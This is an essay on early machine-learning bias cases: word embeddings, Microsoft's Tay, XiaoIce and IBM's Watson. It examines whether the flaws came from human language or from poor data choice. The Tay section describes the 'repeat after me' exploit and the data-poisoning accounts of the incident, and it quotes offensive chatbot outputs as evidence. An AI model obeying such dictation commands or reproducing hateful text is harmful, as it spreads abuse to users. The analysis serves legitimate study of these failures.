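# Early cases of machines learning human prejudice from data, before large language models

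## Learning from human data: the question and the basic concepts

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. A few months later researchers found gender and racial stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers used to represent words in much of the language software of the time. Both cases became standard evidence that machines that learn from people pick up their faults.

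These cases may show only that somebody chose the data badly. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, was soon "deeply sorry" for the tweets, but a company can be sorry for letting the wrong material in without conceding anything about human language in general. The question is whether the cases show instead that learning from human data brings human flaws along with it. More careful collection would fix a bad choice of data, but it may not help much if the flaws come from learning from human data at all.

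### What a system learns from

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a machine-learning system gets its rules from examples. Engineers gather the examples and run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until the model's outputs closely match the examples. Then they use the model on new cases.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the goal of one common kind of training as finding the function f that minimizes the average of J(f(x), y) over the training data. Here x is an input, such as a photograph, y is the answer stored with it, and J is a penalty for any mismatch between the model's answer, f(x), and the stored one. The model therefore scores best by reproducing the stored answers, even where they are wrong or unkind.

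One form of human-supplied example is a corpus, or body of text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) found stereotypes in an embedding trained on a web crawl of about 840 billion words. Nobody had to label the text, because the training procedure used counts of which words appeared near which others.

A label is an answer that a person attaches to an example, such as "smiling" for a photograph or a score for a job applicant. Labelling a smile is close to plain observation, while scoring an applicant is a judgement, but the two kinds of label look alike in a table of data.

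Records of past decisions (hires, loans, arrests) serve the same purpose as labels, although the people who made the decisions weren't trying to teach a machine. Testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) warned that such records, when used for hiring, may reflect past prejudice and may be a poor sample of the people the employer will assess.

Some systems also learn from live conversation, updating from new inputs while people use them, which engineers call online learning. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported Microsoft's promise that the chatbot would get smarter the more people talked to it, though this doesn't establish that Tay actually learned this way. Engineers can inspect a corpus before they train on it, but in online learning people contribute data after release, and they may know they are doing so.

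### Facts, attitudes and skews

A human text or record can contain at least three things that a reader would want to keep apart.

Human data can contain facts about the world. Most nurses are women, and text about nurses reflects that. Caliskan and colleagues compared 50 occupation words with US labour statistics for 2015. The closer a word was to female terms in the word embedding, the larger the share of women in that occupation, with a correlation of 0.90.

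Text can contain the attitudes of the people who wrote it, such as contempt for a group. One word embedding associated European-American names with pleasant words more strongly than it did African-American names. No labour statistic corresponds to this difference.

And it can contain a skew in who got recorded. Data from smartphone apps miss many poorer and older people, who are less likely to own the phones. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, as Suresh and Guttag note, against 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Text has a skew of its own, because writers leave out what readers will assume. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". A program that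 merely counted such pairs would conclude that nurses are more male than quarterbacks. (Word embeddings avoid this particular mistake, since they draw on all the company that a word keeps.)

A skewed sample, a prejudiced record and an accurate record of real inequality can produce the same pattern in data. Suppose a trade employs 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group does good work. If a personnel file happens to include all the men but only 20 of the women, 5 of them good workers, it gives success rates of 50 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women. A complete file gives the same rates if a prejudiced supervisor marked down 25 of the 50 good women. A complete and accurate file would also give these rates in a different trade, where only 25 of the 100 women did good work because they had been denied training. A model that predicts good work from sex will learn the same gap from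 each file. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general point that an unrepresentative sample can create correlations very similar to those left by historical injustice.

Nothing in the training procedure separates the different kinds of association. Arvind Narayanan, one of the three researchers behind the *Science* paper, made this point in August 2016 in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The post divides the associations in language into prejudices, facts about the world and innocuous ones (flowers are pleasant, insects are not), and adds that algorithms have no good way of telling them apart. His list leaves out skew in the data, the problem that better data collection can most easily fix. A reader of the post, Harald Korneliussen, noted that a text ranting against the association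 between men and programming would probably strengthen it, because the words still appear close together.

Copying a fact can also do harm. Women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. Should an image search for "CEO" return 5 per cent women? Suresh and Guttag answer that the people affected, among others, have to judge the harm, and that their judgement may go against data that reflect the world perfectly. They call this problem historical bias, a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model should carry. Whether someone finds historical bias in a dataset therefore depends on how they think the world should be, which more data can't settle.

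Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from the word "bias", which most people outside machine learning use for something bad. In machine learning it can mean prior information of any kind, which a system needs in order to generalise at all. Joanna Bryson, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, used it in that neutral sense when she said "Bias is not a bad word" in a talk reported by the trade publication DataIQ.

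### An older division

Twenty years before Tay, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) classified biases by where they come from.

Pre-existing bias has its roots in society or in the people who commission and build a system. One example is a loan-advising program that marks down applicants from poor or high-crime neighbourhoods, as prejudiced lenders had done before it. Technical bias comes from the limits or design of the technology. A program that schedules take-offs in alphabetical order by airline favours those near the top of the list, even though nobody intends to disadvantage the others. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers assumed. For example, a cash machine that relies on written instructions becomes biased when a bank installs it in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

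Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote mostly about programs whose rules people wrote by hand. In their loan program, someone had to decide that the address should count. When a program learns from data, pre-existing bias can enter without such a decision, because the program can form the rule from thousands of old loans without anyone stating it. Online learning also blurs the line between pre-existing and emergent bias. If users teach a chatbot to insult people, their contempt is pre-existing, but it enters the system only during use, as emergent bias does.

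### The two readings

According to the inheritance reading, a system trained on ordinary human data will take on human flaws because training rewards it for reproducing that data, flaws included. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes this as something one could easily hypothesise, given that human language contains biases. Narayanan made the stronger claim that AI trained on language will "inevitably imbibe" these biases.

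Narayanan's confidence rested on the distributional hypothesis, the theory that a word's meaning lies in how people use it. People's use of words reflects their prejudices as well as their knowledge, so a system that learns usage well will learn both. Removing the prejudice from its representation of language also removes some meaning. He advised leaving the representation alone and controlling how the system acts on it, much as people learn not to act on their own implicit biases.

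The theory of meaning is the weak point in the argument. Hal Daumé III, commenting under the post, could not see how "male" was part of the meaning of "doctor". He granted the correlation, but suspected that the claim "bias is meaning" was true only by definition. Bryson replied that it might go too far to say that all bias is meaning, but maintained that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have for its use. Daumé's objection weakens the claim that removing a stereotype must damage meaning, but not the more modest claim that a system which learns from word statistics will pick the stereotype up.

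The researchers softened their wording before publication. The title of their August 2016 draft stated that language corpora "necessarily contain human biases"; the published title omits "necessarily" and calls the biases "human-like". Bryson (2016) later added a note to her blog post on the draft, calling the *Science* version far more accurate and admitting to some mortification about parts of the earlier one. In the published paper, the researchers state that if a system learns enough about language to understand and produce it, it will also acquire historic cultural associations, some of them objectionable.

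The data-selection reading holds that the flaws came from the data people collected or let in, and that better-chosen data would have avoided them. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave the best-known statement of this view in June 2020. PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph into a sharp face, had turned a blurred Barack Obama into a white man. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote on Twitter, in a post reproduced by the online magazine The Gradient. He said that PULSE used a network trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African.

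PULSE's developers also blamed the data. When they trained the system on a more diverse set of faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 per cent, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an account of the dispute from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is respectable, but the system still got race wrong for roughly 10 to 20 per cent of faces.

LeCun's critics raised several objections. The artist Mario Klingemann, quoted in Clark (2020), thought the underlying network could produce diverse faces and blamed the algorithm that searched it. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that a focus on data alone plays down systemic bias in the research community. Clark observed that there are far fewer datasets of people from Senegal than of people from elsewhere. The sociologist Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*,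 argued that talk of biased data can deflect responsibility, because it places the source of the problem outside AI. None of these objections refutes LeCun's narrow claim about the faces, but Clark's is the most awkward for it, because advice to choose better data doesn't help where nobody has collected any.

### What each reading predicts

If flaws come with ordinary human language, they should appear across ordinary corpora, whereas on the data-selection reading they should come and go with the source. The early embedding work favours inheritance. Caliskan and colleagues got substantially similar results from a second corpus and a second kind of embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender stereotypes even in embeddings trained on Google News, where one might have hoped for better because many of the writers are professional journalists. But these corpora are all English text from roughly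 the same period, so the agreement could reflect one culture at one time.

If the data-selection reading is right, better-chosen data should make the flaw disappear. Under the inheritance reading, the flaw should persist as long as the data remain ordinary. Supporters of either reading can easily explain away a bad result. If the flaw persists, they can say the data were still bad, and if it disappears, they can say the cleaned data were no longer ordinary human data. For a meaningful test, supporters of the data-selection reading have to name a source that the builders could really have used, and supporters of the inheritance reading have to define "ordinary" beforehand.

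The last difference between the two readings is the role of malice. On the inheritance reading, a system can learn prejudice from millions of people writing in good faith. On the data-selection reading, carelessness is enough to cause the flaw, but the clearest cases involve data poisoning, in which someone deliberately feeds a system bad examples to change its behaviour. If the flaw would not have appeared without a few hostile contributors, inheritance from ordinary people explains little of it.

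### Why the answer changes from case to case

A hypothetical example in Suresh and Guttag's paper shows how both readings can be right. An engineer is building a smile detector that too often misses women's smiles. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model, trained on people's ratings of job candidates, that predicts few women will be suitable. He also gathers many more records of women, but nothing changes. More data helped the smile detector because it had too few pictures of women. The hiring model already had plenty of records of women, but its labels were people's opinions of the candidates, and more opinions from the same source repeated the same prejudice.

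Suresh and Guttag put this in symbols. A sampling function s selects people from the population. Two other functions, r and t, turn each person's real features and real outcome into the features and label recorded in the dataset. Collecting more data changes s, but it cannot help if the fault lies in r or t, because every new record passes through the same distortion. In the invented trade above, finding the 80 missing women repairs only the first of the three files.

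They also assign historical bias to r and t, but it fits less neatly there because, by their definition, it remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. The dataset may then contain no error to correct, and someone has to decide that the model should depart from the record.

A model can also work less well for one group even when no one's prejudice has passed into it and the data were well chosen by the usual standard of sampling. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a representative sample will contain few of its members, and the model will probably be less reliable for them. The remedy is to give the group a larger share of the sample than it has of the population.

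Real datasets often mix these things. Police forces and courts have used arrests as a stand-in for crime, but where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest records will show more crime there than an even-handed count would. Officers' attitudes may also affect whom they stop. Even a perfect record of crime could show more of it in poorer districts because of their history. Evening out the patrols would correct only the first of these effects, and a model trained on the new records would still reflect the other two.

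## Tay: what happened in March 2016 and whether the chatbot learned it

Tay is harder to classify than the smile detector or the hiring model because Microsoft never published the chatbot's design. The only evidence of whether Tay learned its racism from the people who talked to it is a few lines of publicity, its tweets, and Microsoft's statements after things went wrong.

### What Microsoft said it had built

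Microsoft's research arm and the team behind its Bing search engine wanted Tay to talk like an American aged 18 to 24. They released it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. On launch day, Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that the company had given no details of the AI techniques it used.

Microsoft said a little more about the data. OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quoted a passage from Tay's website, according to which the main source was anonymised public data that the developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Staff, including improvisational comedians, had also written material. The passage doesn't identify the public data. CNNMoney (2016), also citing Microsoft, reported that Tay's responses were "mined from public data". Taken literally, this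 means that Tay found its replies instead of composing them, but the phrase comes from publicity and may not be precise.

Much of the later story relies on Microsoft's promise that Tay would get smarter with use. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the full sentence, which ends "so the experience can be more personalized for you". OnMSFT listed the personal data that Tay would use for this: a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, zip code and relationship status. Storing these details is a form of learning, but it would not make Tay repeat one user's insults to another. Microsoft may have meant more than this, since Kati London, one of its researchers, makes the same promise without mentioning personalisation in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

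### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay first tweeted on Wednesday 23 March. *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), on the Nigerian site TechCabal, gives the time as 1:14 p.m. If that was Lagos time, it was 8:14 a.m. in New York.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, pieced together much of what followed from Twitter threads and message boards. He published his account on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 (he gives no time zone), a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking anyone they consider mainstream or politically correct. For several hours they baited the chatbot more or less at random and laughed at the replies. Thomas saw no sign that they understood how Tay worked or had changed its behavior.

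At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that the phrase "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever the user sent next. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that it worked.

In one exchange reported by BuzzFeed News, a user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such things. The same user then tried "repeat after me", and it worked. Tay also had a feature that circled a face in a photograph and posted a message over it, which other people misused by sending in pictures of Hitler.

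Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity and similar content. It also gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that an early reply seemed to favour Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world, but that later replies on the subject were nearly identical to one another and began "Gamer Gate sux". The Post suspected that staff had stepped in during the day, while Thomas took the repeated reply to be a standing rule against trolls. In either case, a person probably wrote it, so some of what Tay posted came from neither users nor mined data.

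Tay signed off just after midnight with a tweet about needing sleep. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That is about 100 tweets a minute over sixteen hours, too many for staff to read before they went out. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst ones, including a call for genocide.

### The apology and the accidental return

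Microsoft changed its explanation within two days. In a statement on 24 March, which The Verge added to its report, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another statement that day, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed users who had coordinated to "abuse Tay's commenting skills".

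Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised on 25 March for what he described as a coordinated attack that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", which he attributed to a "critical oversight". The Washington Post pointed out that he didn't specify what Microsoft had overlooked. His explanation of the attack no longer mentioned learning, though he did say more generally that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". He said the company had stress-tested Tay and had hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China. Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

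Tay returned five days later. Microsoft said that it had switched the account on by accident while testing. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reported that the account tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" at itself and several others, several times a second, swamping the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, put the total at 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes.

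Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* suggested that the message was probably a preset reply for people who wrote too often, and that Tay had triggered it by writing to itself. If so, this is another sign that the program contained fixed rules, whatever else it contained.

### Did Tay learn from its users?

Most people who wrote about Tay assumed that it had learned to make prejudiced remarks. The day after the launch, Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in real-time machine learning. Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published a fuller account, *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), in which Tay at first only repeats what the trolls say but soon has "learned" to say such things unprompted. Among scholars, Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*,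 an article about how users saw Tay's personality, also describe it as learning from its interactions on Twitter.

Computer security specialists then made Tay a stock example of data poisoning. According to *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data, and attackers used "repeat after me" to skew that data towards racist language. It says Tay then internalised the language and repeated it, unprompted, to innocent users. A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, also uses Tay to introduce data poisoning.

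Tay was poisoned only if the trolls' words changed how it later talked to other people, which echoing a phrase once would not show. The catalogue asserts this change but gives no example. In a copy of an earlier version kept by Hack Liberty, the Tay entry cites only Microsoft's apology, which never identified the weakness.

Thomas reproduced better evidence from a different chatbot. A programmer had written on the forum Hacker News that his bot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. Using the logs, he traced its new hatred of Asians to one particularly vitriolic person. He left the bot running, and after some months and many conversations it was less racist, with occasional lapses. So a chatbot can pick up prejudice from the people who talk to it, and the owner of the logs can trace its source. Microsoft has not published a comparable account of Tay's logs.

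Failing that, it would help to have measured whether Tay's replies got worse over the day. The Future of Life Institute describes Tay going from echoing users to unprompted abuse, which would be good evidence if someone had counted the unprompted replies hour by hour. Even then, the counts would be hard to interpret, because more people came to bait Tay as word spread, and more baiting would produce more offensive replies even from a program that learned nothing.

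Tay's opinions also did not obviously move in one direction. The Verge found that within fifteen hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now". Steady indoctrination should have produced more consistent opinions, although users who disagreed with one another might have taught it both positions.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, took an intermediate view in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). He accepted that Tay worked users' text into its replies and tweets, but thought "learning" was a poor word for a statistical process of recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. The word matters less than he suggests for the question of where a machine's human flaws come from. A program that stores one user's insult and repeats it to another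 has acquired the insult from human data, whatever we call the process. But Hammond gave no example of Tay doing this either.

### The case for dictation

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, thought the whole story of a corrupted AI was false. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". He described the threads behind the worst tweets. The attacker typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed to do its best, the attacker sent something offensive, and Tay posted it back. The attacker then took a screenshot of only the last message, so that it looked like Tay's own opinion. Ottenheimer likened this to playing back a recording of your own voice and announcing that the tape recorder is alive.

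The timeline supports the theory that users dictated Tay's offensive tweets. By Thomas's account, hours of ordinary trolling achieved little, and then a single phrase let anyone make the account tweet whatever they wanted. The theory is also more consistent with Microsoft's later description of a vulnerability than with its earlier statements about learning. The Verge searched the tweets separately and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

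"Many" is a weaker claim than "almost always", though. Ottenheimer wrote that The Verge had reached the same conclusion as he had, but The Verge also reported that some of Tay's weirder remarks had come out unprompted. He was also inconsistent in his own post, writing in one place that every objectionable statement began with the command and a few lines later that nearly every one did. He gave no figures, and he described the small sample he published as non-random.

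Thomas agreed that the "repeat after me" command was behind the worst cases. He reasoned that training a system to chat wouldn't necessarily make it obey such an order. He guessed that programmers had written the command as a rule early on, so that they could feed in text and see what happened, and that nobody had removed it. That would make the failure one of quality control. BuzzFeed News instead described the command as a game that Microsoft had built in for users. In either case, the command was a rule that Tay didn't learn from data.

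Thomas's first version went further, stating that dictated text entered Tay's language system and became available for reuse, so that the more the trolls talked, the more Tay drew on their vocabulary. MITRE's catalogue still makes essentially the same claim. Thomas then searched for cases in which dictated text had turned up again later, found none, and added a note saying he now thought the paragraph was wrong. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated the text directly after the command and never again. One person's search through a partly deleted set of tweets can't prove that Tay never reused the text. But he was looking for evidence to support a claim he had already published, so his failure to find any is more telling than a sceptic's would be.

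Thomas then tried, with less success, to trace the rule to ALICE, a free chatbot that runs on hand-written rules. He described the attempt in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). A reader had told him that chatroom bots built the same way had shown similar weaknesses in the 1990s. He found a published set of ALICE rules with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and tried both phrases on the base version of ALICE, which anyone could use online.

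When told "Repeat this", ALICE echoed the words that followed. It answered "Repeat after me", the phrase the trolls had used, with only three dots. In the published rules, the same phrase led to a request to have a conversation and "not play word games". Neither version repeated the user's words after that phrase, as Tay did. For Thomas to be right, somebody must have rewritten the rule before it reached Tay, which would leave little to connect it with ALICE. Ottenheimer nonetheless called the result scientific proof. Thomas had been more careful in his first post, warning that he had no access to the code and might be wrong.

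The theory that users dictated Tay's offensive tweets doesn't depend on ALICE, because anyone on Twitter that evening could see the "repeat after me" command work. Its main problem is that it doesn't explain the tweets nobody dictated.

### Old tweets in the training data

In his post *TayAndYou*, whose full title calls the chatbot "toxic before human contact", machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity blamed what Microsoft had put into Tay before the launch. He showed that a reply people had found witty duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. He argued that most of the replies that attracted attention, clever or offensive, were probably near-copies of old tweets too. If so, Tay could have produced the offensive ones without learning anything from trolls. Merity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning.

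Merity, who said he was speculating, guessed that Tay used a recurrent neural network, a model that writes a reply one word at a time, similar to a conversational system Google had already described. Google had trained its system on film and television subtitles, among other texts, and journalists marvelled at its bleak answers about morality and the purpose of existence. Merity thought Google's system was more or less producing film quotations at random. Such a network can also reproduce whole passages if it fits its training examples too closely, which engineers call overfitting.

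A retrieval-based chatbot, which picks a stored reply to the stored message most like the user's, would be more likely to produce exact copies. CNNMoney's phrase about mined responses fits that design. So does a comment under Thomas's post from someone who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft and insisted that it was "a search engine" and had nothing to do with AI. The commenter was anonymous, so the remark deserves only a little weight. OnMSFT also noticed on launch day that Tay sometimes repeated replies, as a program with a limited stock of them would.

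Merity was more confident than his evidence justified. He showed only one matched pair, a joke, and gave no count of matches, so the offensive replies may have had a different origin. People on Twitter also often repeat each other's lines, so a match doesn't prove that Tay's data contained that particular tweet, although after a gap of a month it is the natural inference. An outsider could check his theory, however. If someone found an identical tweet from before 23 March for one of the notorious replies, the trolls of that day would not be to blame for that reply.

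Besides old data, Merity listed the echo command among Tay's flaws. He also listed its picture captions, since they drew on a small number of phrases that users could exploit.

### Replies that nobody dictated

The unprompted replies are the best test of the three explanations, but they are also the most poorly documented. Microsoft deleted nearly all of the offensive tweets, as Gizmodo noted. Most of what survives is screenshots, many of them chosen and cropped by trolls, and some might be fake. Business Insider reported that some offensive tweets did not follow the command, but Thomas complained that it seemed to rely on pictures the trolls had posted, so he couldn't check what came just before. Outside analysts also did not have Tay's code.

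One of Tay's replies is better documented than the rest. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Guardian picked the reply out of what it called a long and fairly banal conversation. Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and confirmed that no "repeat after me" came before the reply.

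IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives this reply as its example of Tay internalising the trolls' language. The trolls supplied plenty of material about Hitler, but the article quotes no message in which a troll connected Hitler with atheism, or either of them with Gervais. The example therefore shows only that Tay had picked up the words somewhere.

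Dictation can't explain the reply, as Thomas conceded. Ottenheimer dismissed it as an illogical sequence from "an invested attack". That account is hard to reconcile with the Guardian's description of the conversation, and it wouldn't explain the sentence even if it were true.

Training data explains the reply better. To Thomas, it looked typical of a program that draws on a large corpus, links Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and then attaches them to the wrong man. He imagined the same sentence pattern crediting Gervais's religion to "Jesus, the inventor of Christianity". People had been bringing Hitler into online arguments about atheism for years before Tay existed, so an ordinary collection of tweets could easily have contained these associations. The reply supports Merity's view that the fault lay in the training data, but its jumbled wording is not the near-exact copying he described,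 and it remains unclear whether Tay was repeating a tweet or assembling one.

New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that when a user asked Tay "Did the Holocaust happen?", it answered "It was made up", followed by an emoji of clapping hands. Trolls could have taught Tay that answer. The user doesn't seem to have dictated it, since the reported exchange contains a question and no command to repeat it, although a cropped screenshot could have left one out.

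A third possibility is that the reply originally had nothing to do with the Holocaust. "It was made up" can answer any question about whether something happened. A program that matched the form of the question could have taken the words from a conversation about a film plot or a celebrity rumour. In that case, the words need not have come from an anti-Semite, either in the training data or on the day, and they became Holocaust denial only when the program used them to answer that question. The New America essay makes a compatible point, that Tay had found patterns that let it respond appropriately at times but its intelligence remained profoundly inhuman.

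The Verge recorded two more conflicting replies, both to users who had tweeted the former name of Caitlyn Jenner, the athlete and television personality who came out as a transgender woman in 2015. In one, Tay called her a hero and a beautiful woman. In the other, it wrote, "caitlyn jenner isn't a real woman yet she won woman of the year?" Users had dictated neither reply. The second looks very much like a recycled tweet, because Glamour magazine had honoured Jenner as a woman of the year in the autumn of 2015, when many people complained about it, and a troll in March 2016 would have had less reason to bring it up. Together, the replies are roughly what one would expect from a chatbot drawing on a store of tweets by people who disagreed about Jenner.

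### What each explanation means for the two readings

Each explanation could be true of some tweets. Based on the surviving evidence, users dictated most of the worst ones, and the unprompted ones most likely came from material already in the training data. The explanation given in textbooks, that Tay learned its abuse from users during the day, has the least direct support.

Even if that theory is right, it would mainly support the data-selection reading, because a hostile group supplied the bad data on purpose and Microsoft let it in. Hammond listed fixes that others had already proposed, none of which requires a change in human nature: a list of forbidden terms, a limit on what Tay could take from any single user, a ban on using new material in public tweets, or a human moderator. A defender of the inheritance reading could answer that trolls are part of any public a chatbot is likely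 to encounter. According to IEEE Spectrum, the game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted at a user's prompting, argued similarly that a bot that learns to speak on Twitter will naturally learn some abuse. That is a fair criticism of Microsoft's planning, but it concerns Twitter, while the inheritance reading depends on a claim about ordinary human language.

If users dictated the tweets, Tay provides no evidence about learning from human data, because the command would have posted any text they entered. Such tweets support neither reading and belong in a discussion of software testing.

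If Tay's replies came from old tweets, the fault existed before the trolls arrived, which gives supporters of the two readings something to disagree about. Merity blamed data selection, writing that Microsoft should have filtered the training data, at least for anything that discussed Hitler. But Microsoft said that it had filtered the data. Supporters of the inheritance reading can take this as some evidence for their view, since a large company cleaned its public data and Tay still produced contemptuous replies. The evidence is weak because Microsoft never disclosed the data or the filter, and the filter may have been bad.

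Merity's proposed remedy would also have missed some of Tay's offensive tweets. A filter for Hitler would probably have stopped the Gervais reply, but it would have let through "It was made up" and the remark about Jenner, which contains no word that an ordinary blocklist would catch.

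## Other chatbots built from people's conversations

Microsoft had hoped Tay would repeat the success of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce. It says it filtered XiaoIce's training data, roughly as Merity recommended for Tay. XiaoIce's design is public, unlike Tay's.

### XiaoIce

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in May 2014 as a companion for long, friendly conversations. By July 2018 it had 660 million users on more than 40 platforms, according to Zhou, Li and colleagues at Microsoft (2018). Their paper, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, explains step by step how the program chooses a reply.

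XiaoIce first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. Three programs then propose replies. The first searches a store of messages paired with replies and returns up to 400 replies to similar messages. The second, a neural network trained on the same pairs, writes up to 20 new replies. The third searches sentences from public lectures and news quotations and returns up to 400 of them.

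A ranking model scores each candidate on how well it fits the message, the conversation so far and XiaoIce's character. XiaoIce then picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. To train the model, Microsoft had people mark sample replies from 0 to 2. When a user complained of stomach ache, advice about exercise got 0, a question about drinking hot water got 1, and an invitation to chat as a distraction got 2. Replies that keep people talking get higher marks, and the scale has no separate mark for offensive ones.

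Microsoft relied on other parts of the system to keep those out. The stored pairs initially came from social networks, forums, bulletin boards and news comments. Before storing a pair, the software checked that the reply was empathetic and suited XiaoIce's character, and it removed personal information and inappropriate content. If a user's message was improper, or no program found a usable reply, XiaoIce used a line written by staff.

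After the launch, Microsoft also began saving XiaoIce's conversations with its users. It had more than 30 billion pairs from these by May 2018, and Zhou and colleagues report that 70 per cent of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. XiaoIce therefore reused its exchanges with the public on a scale that Tay could not have approached in a day. Since this had not ruined XiaoIce by 2018, talking to the public is not enough by itself to ruin a chatbot.

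The filter in XiaoIce's published design probably doesn't explain the difference between XiaoIce and Tay, because it depends on a module for recognising emotion and opinion that Microsoft released only in July 2018, four years after XiaoIce's launch and two after Tay's. Microsoft may well have used a simpler filter before then, but the paper doesn't describe one. The neural network was also added late, in August 2017, so XiaoIce was still a retrieval-based chatbot when Tay went online. This makes it a little more likely that Tay was one too.

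XiaoIce's users and platforms also differed from Tay's. Many people talked to XiaoIce in private or in chat groups, where few others would see a bad reply, while Tay posted in public to an audience that was collecting screenshots. This difference is only partial, because XiaoIce was also on Weibo, which is public. No campaign like 4chan's against Tay appears in the published account. Chinese censorship could have helped too, by removing some offensive text from the forums before Microsoft collected it and by making users more careful about what they typed. It could also have kept failures out of the news.

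XiaoIce's record is therefore weak evidence for the data-selection reading. Zhou and colleagues measured success by the number of active users and the length of conversations, which averaged 23 turns, and published no count of offensive replies. Microsoft brought the system to the United States in 2016 as Zo, but Zo avoided whole topics, so it wasn't a clean comparison with Tay either. The designers also admitted that no filter on individual sentences can catch everything, because even "Yes" can offend in the wrong context.

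Microsoft also used data to choose XiaoIce's character. Staff sorted millions of users by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying and similar behaviour, and found that most of the well-behaved users were young women. They therefore made the version for WeChat, China's main messaging app, an 18-year-old girl who is always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. The sorting was meant to keep bad behaviour out and may have been accurate, but the resulting character looks much like a stereotype.

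### Watson and the film subtitles

The source of the trouble is easier to identify in the case of IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that beat human champions at the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. At about that time Eric Brown, the IBM scientist in charge of Watson, tried to teach it slang from Urban Dictionary, a website where the public defines informal expressions. Lev-Ram (2013), in *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'*, reported that Watson could not tell polite language from profanity and answered one researcher's question with the word "bullshit". Brown's team removed Urban Dictionary from Watson and built a filter against swearing.

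IBM's choice of Urban Dictionary, which is full of profanity, may not fully explain the problem, because Lev-Ram adds that Watson had also picked up bad habits from Wikipedia, one of the more respectable large public sources. The team applied both remedies, so it is unclear whether removing the dictionary would have been enough. Swearing is a minor flaw, but Watson had learned the words without learning when not to use them, which the people who wrote the definitions knew.

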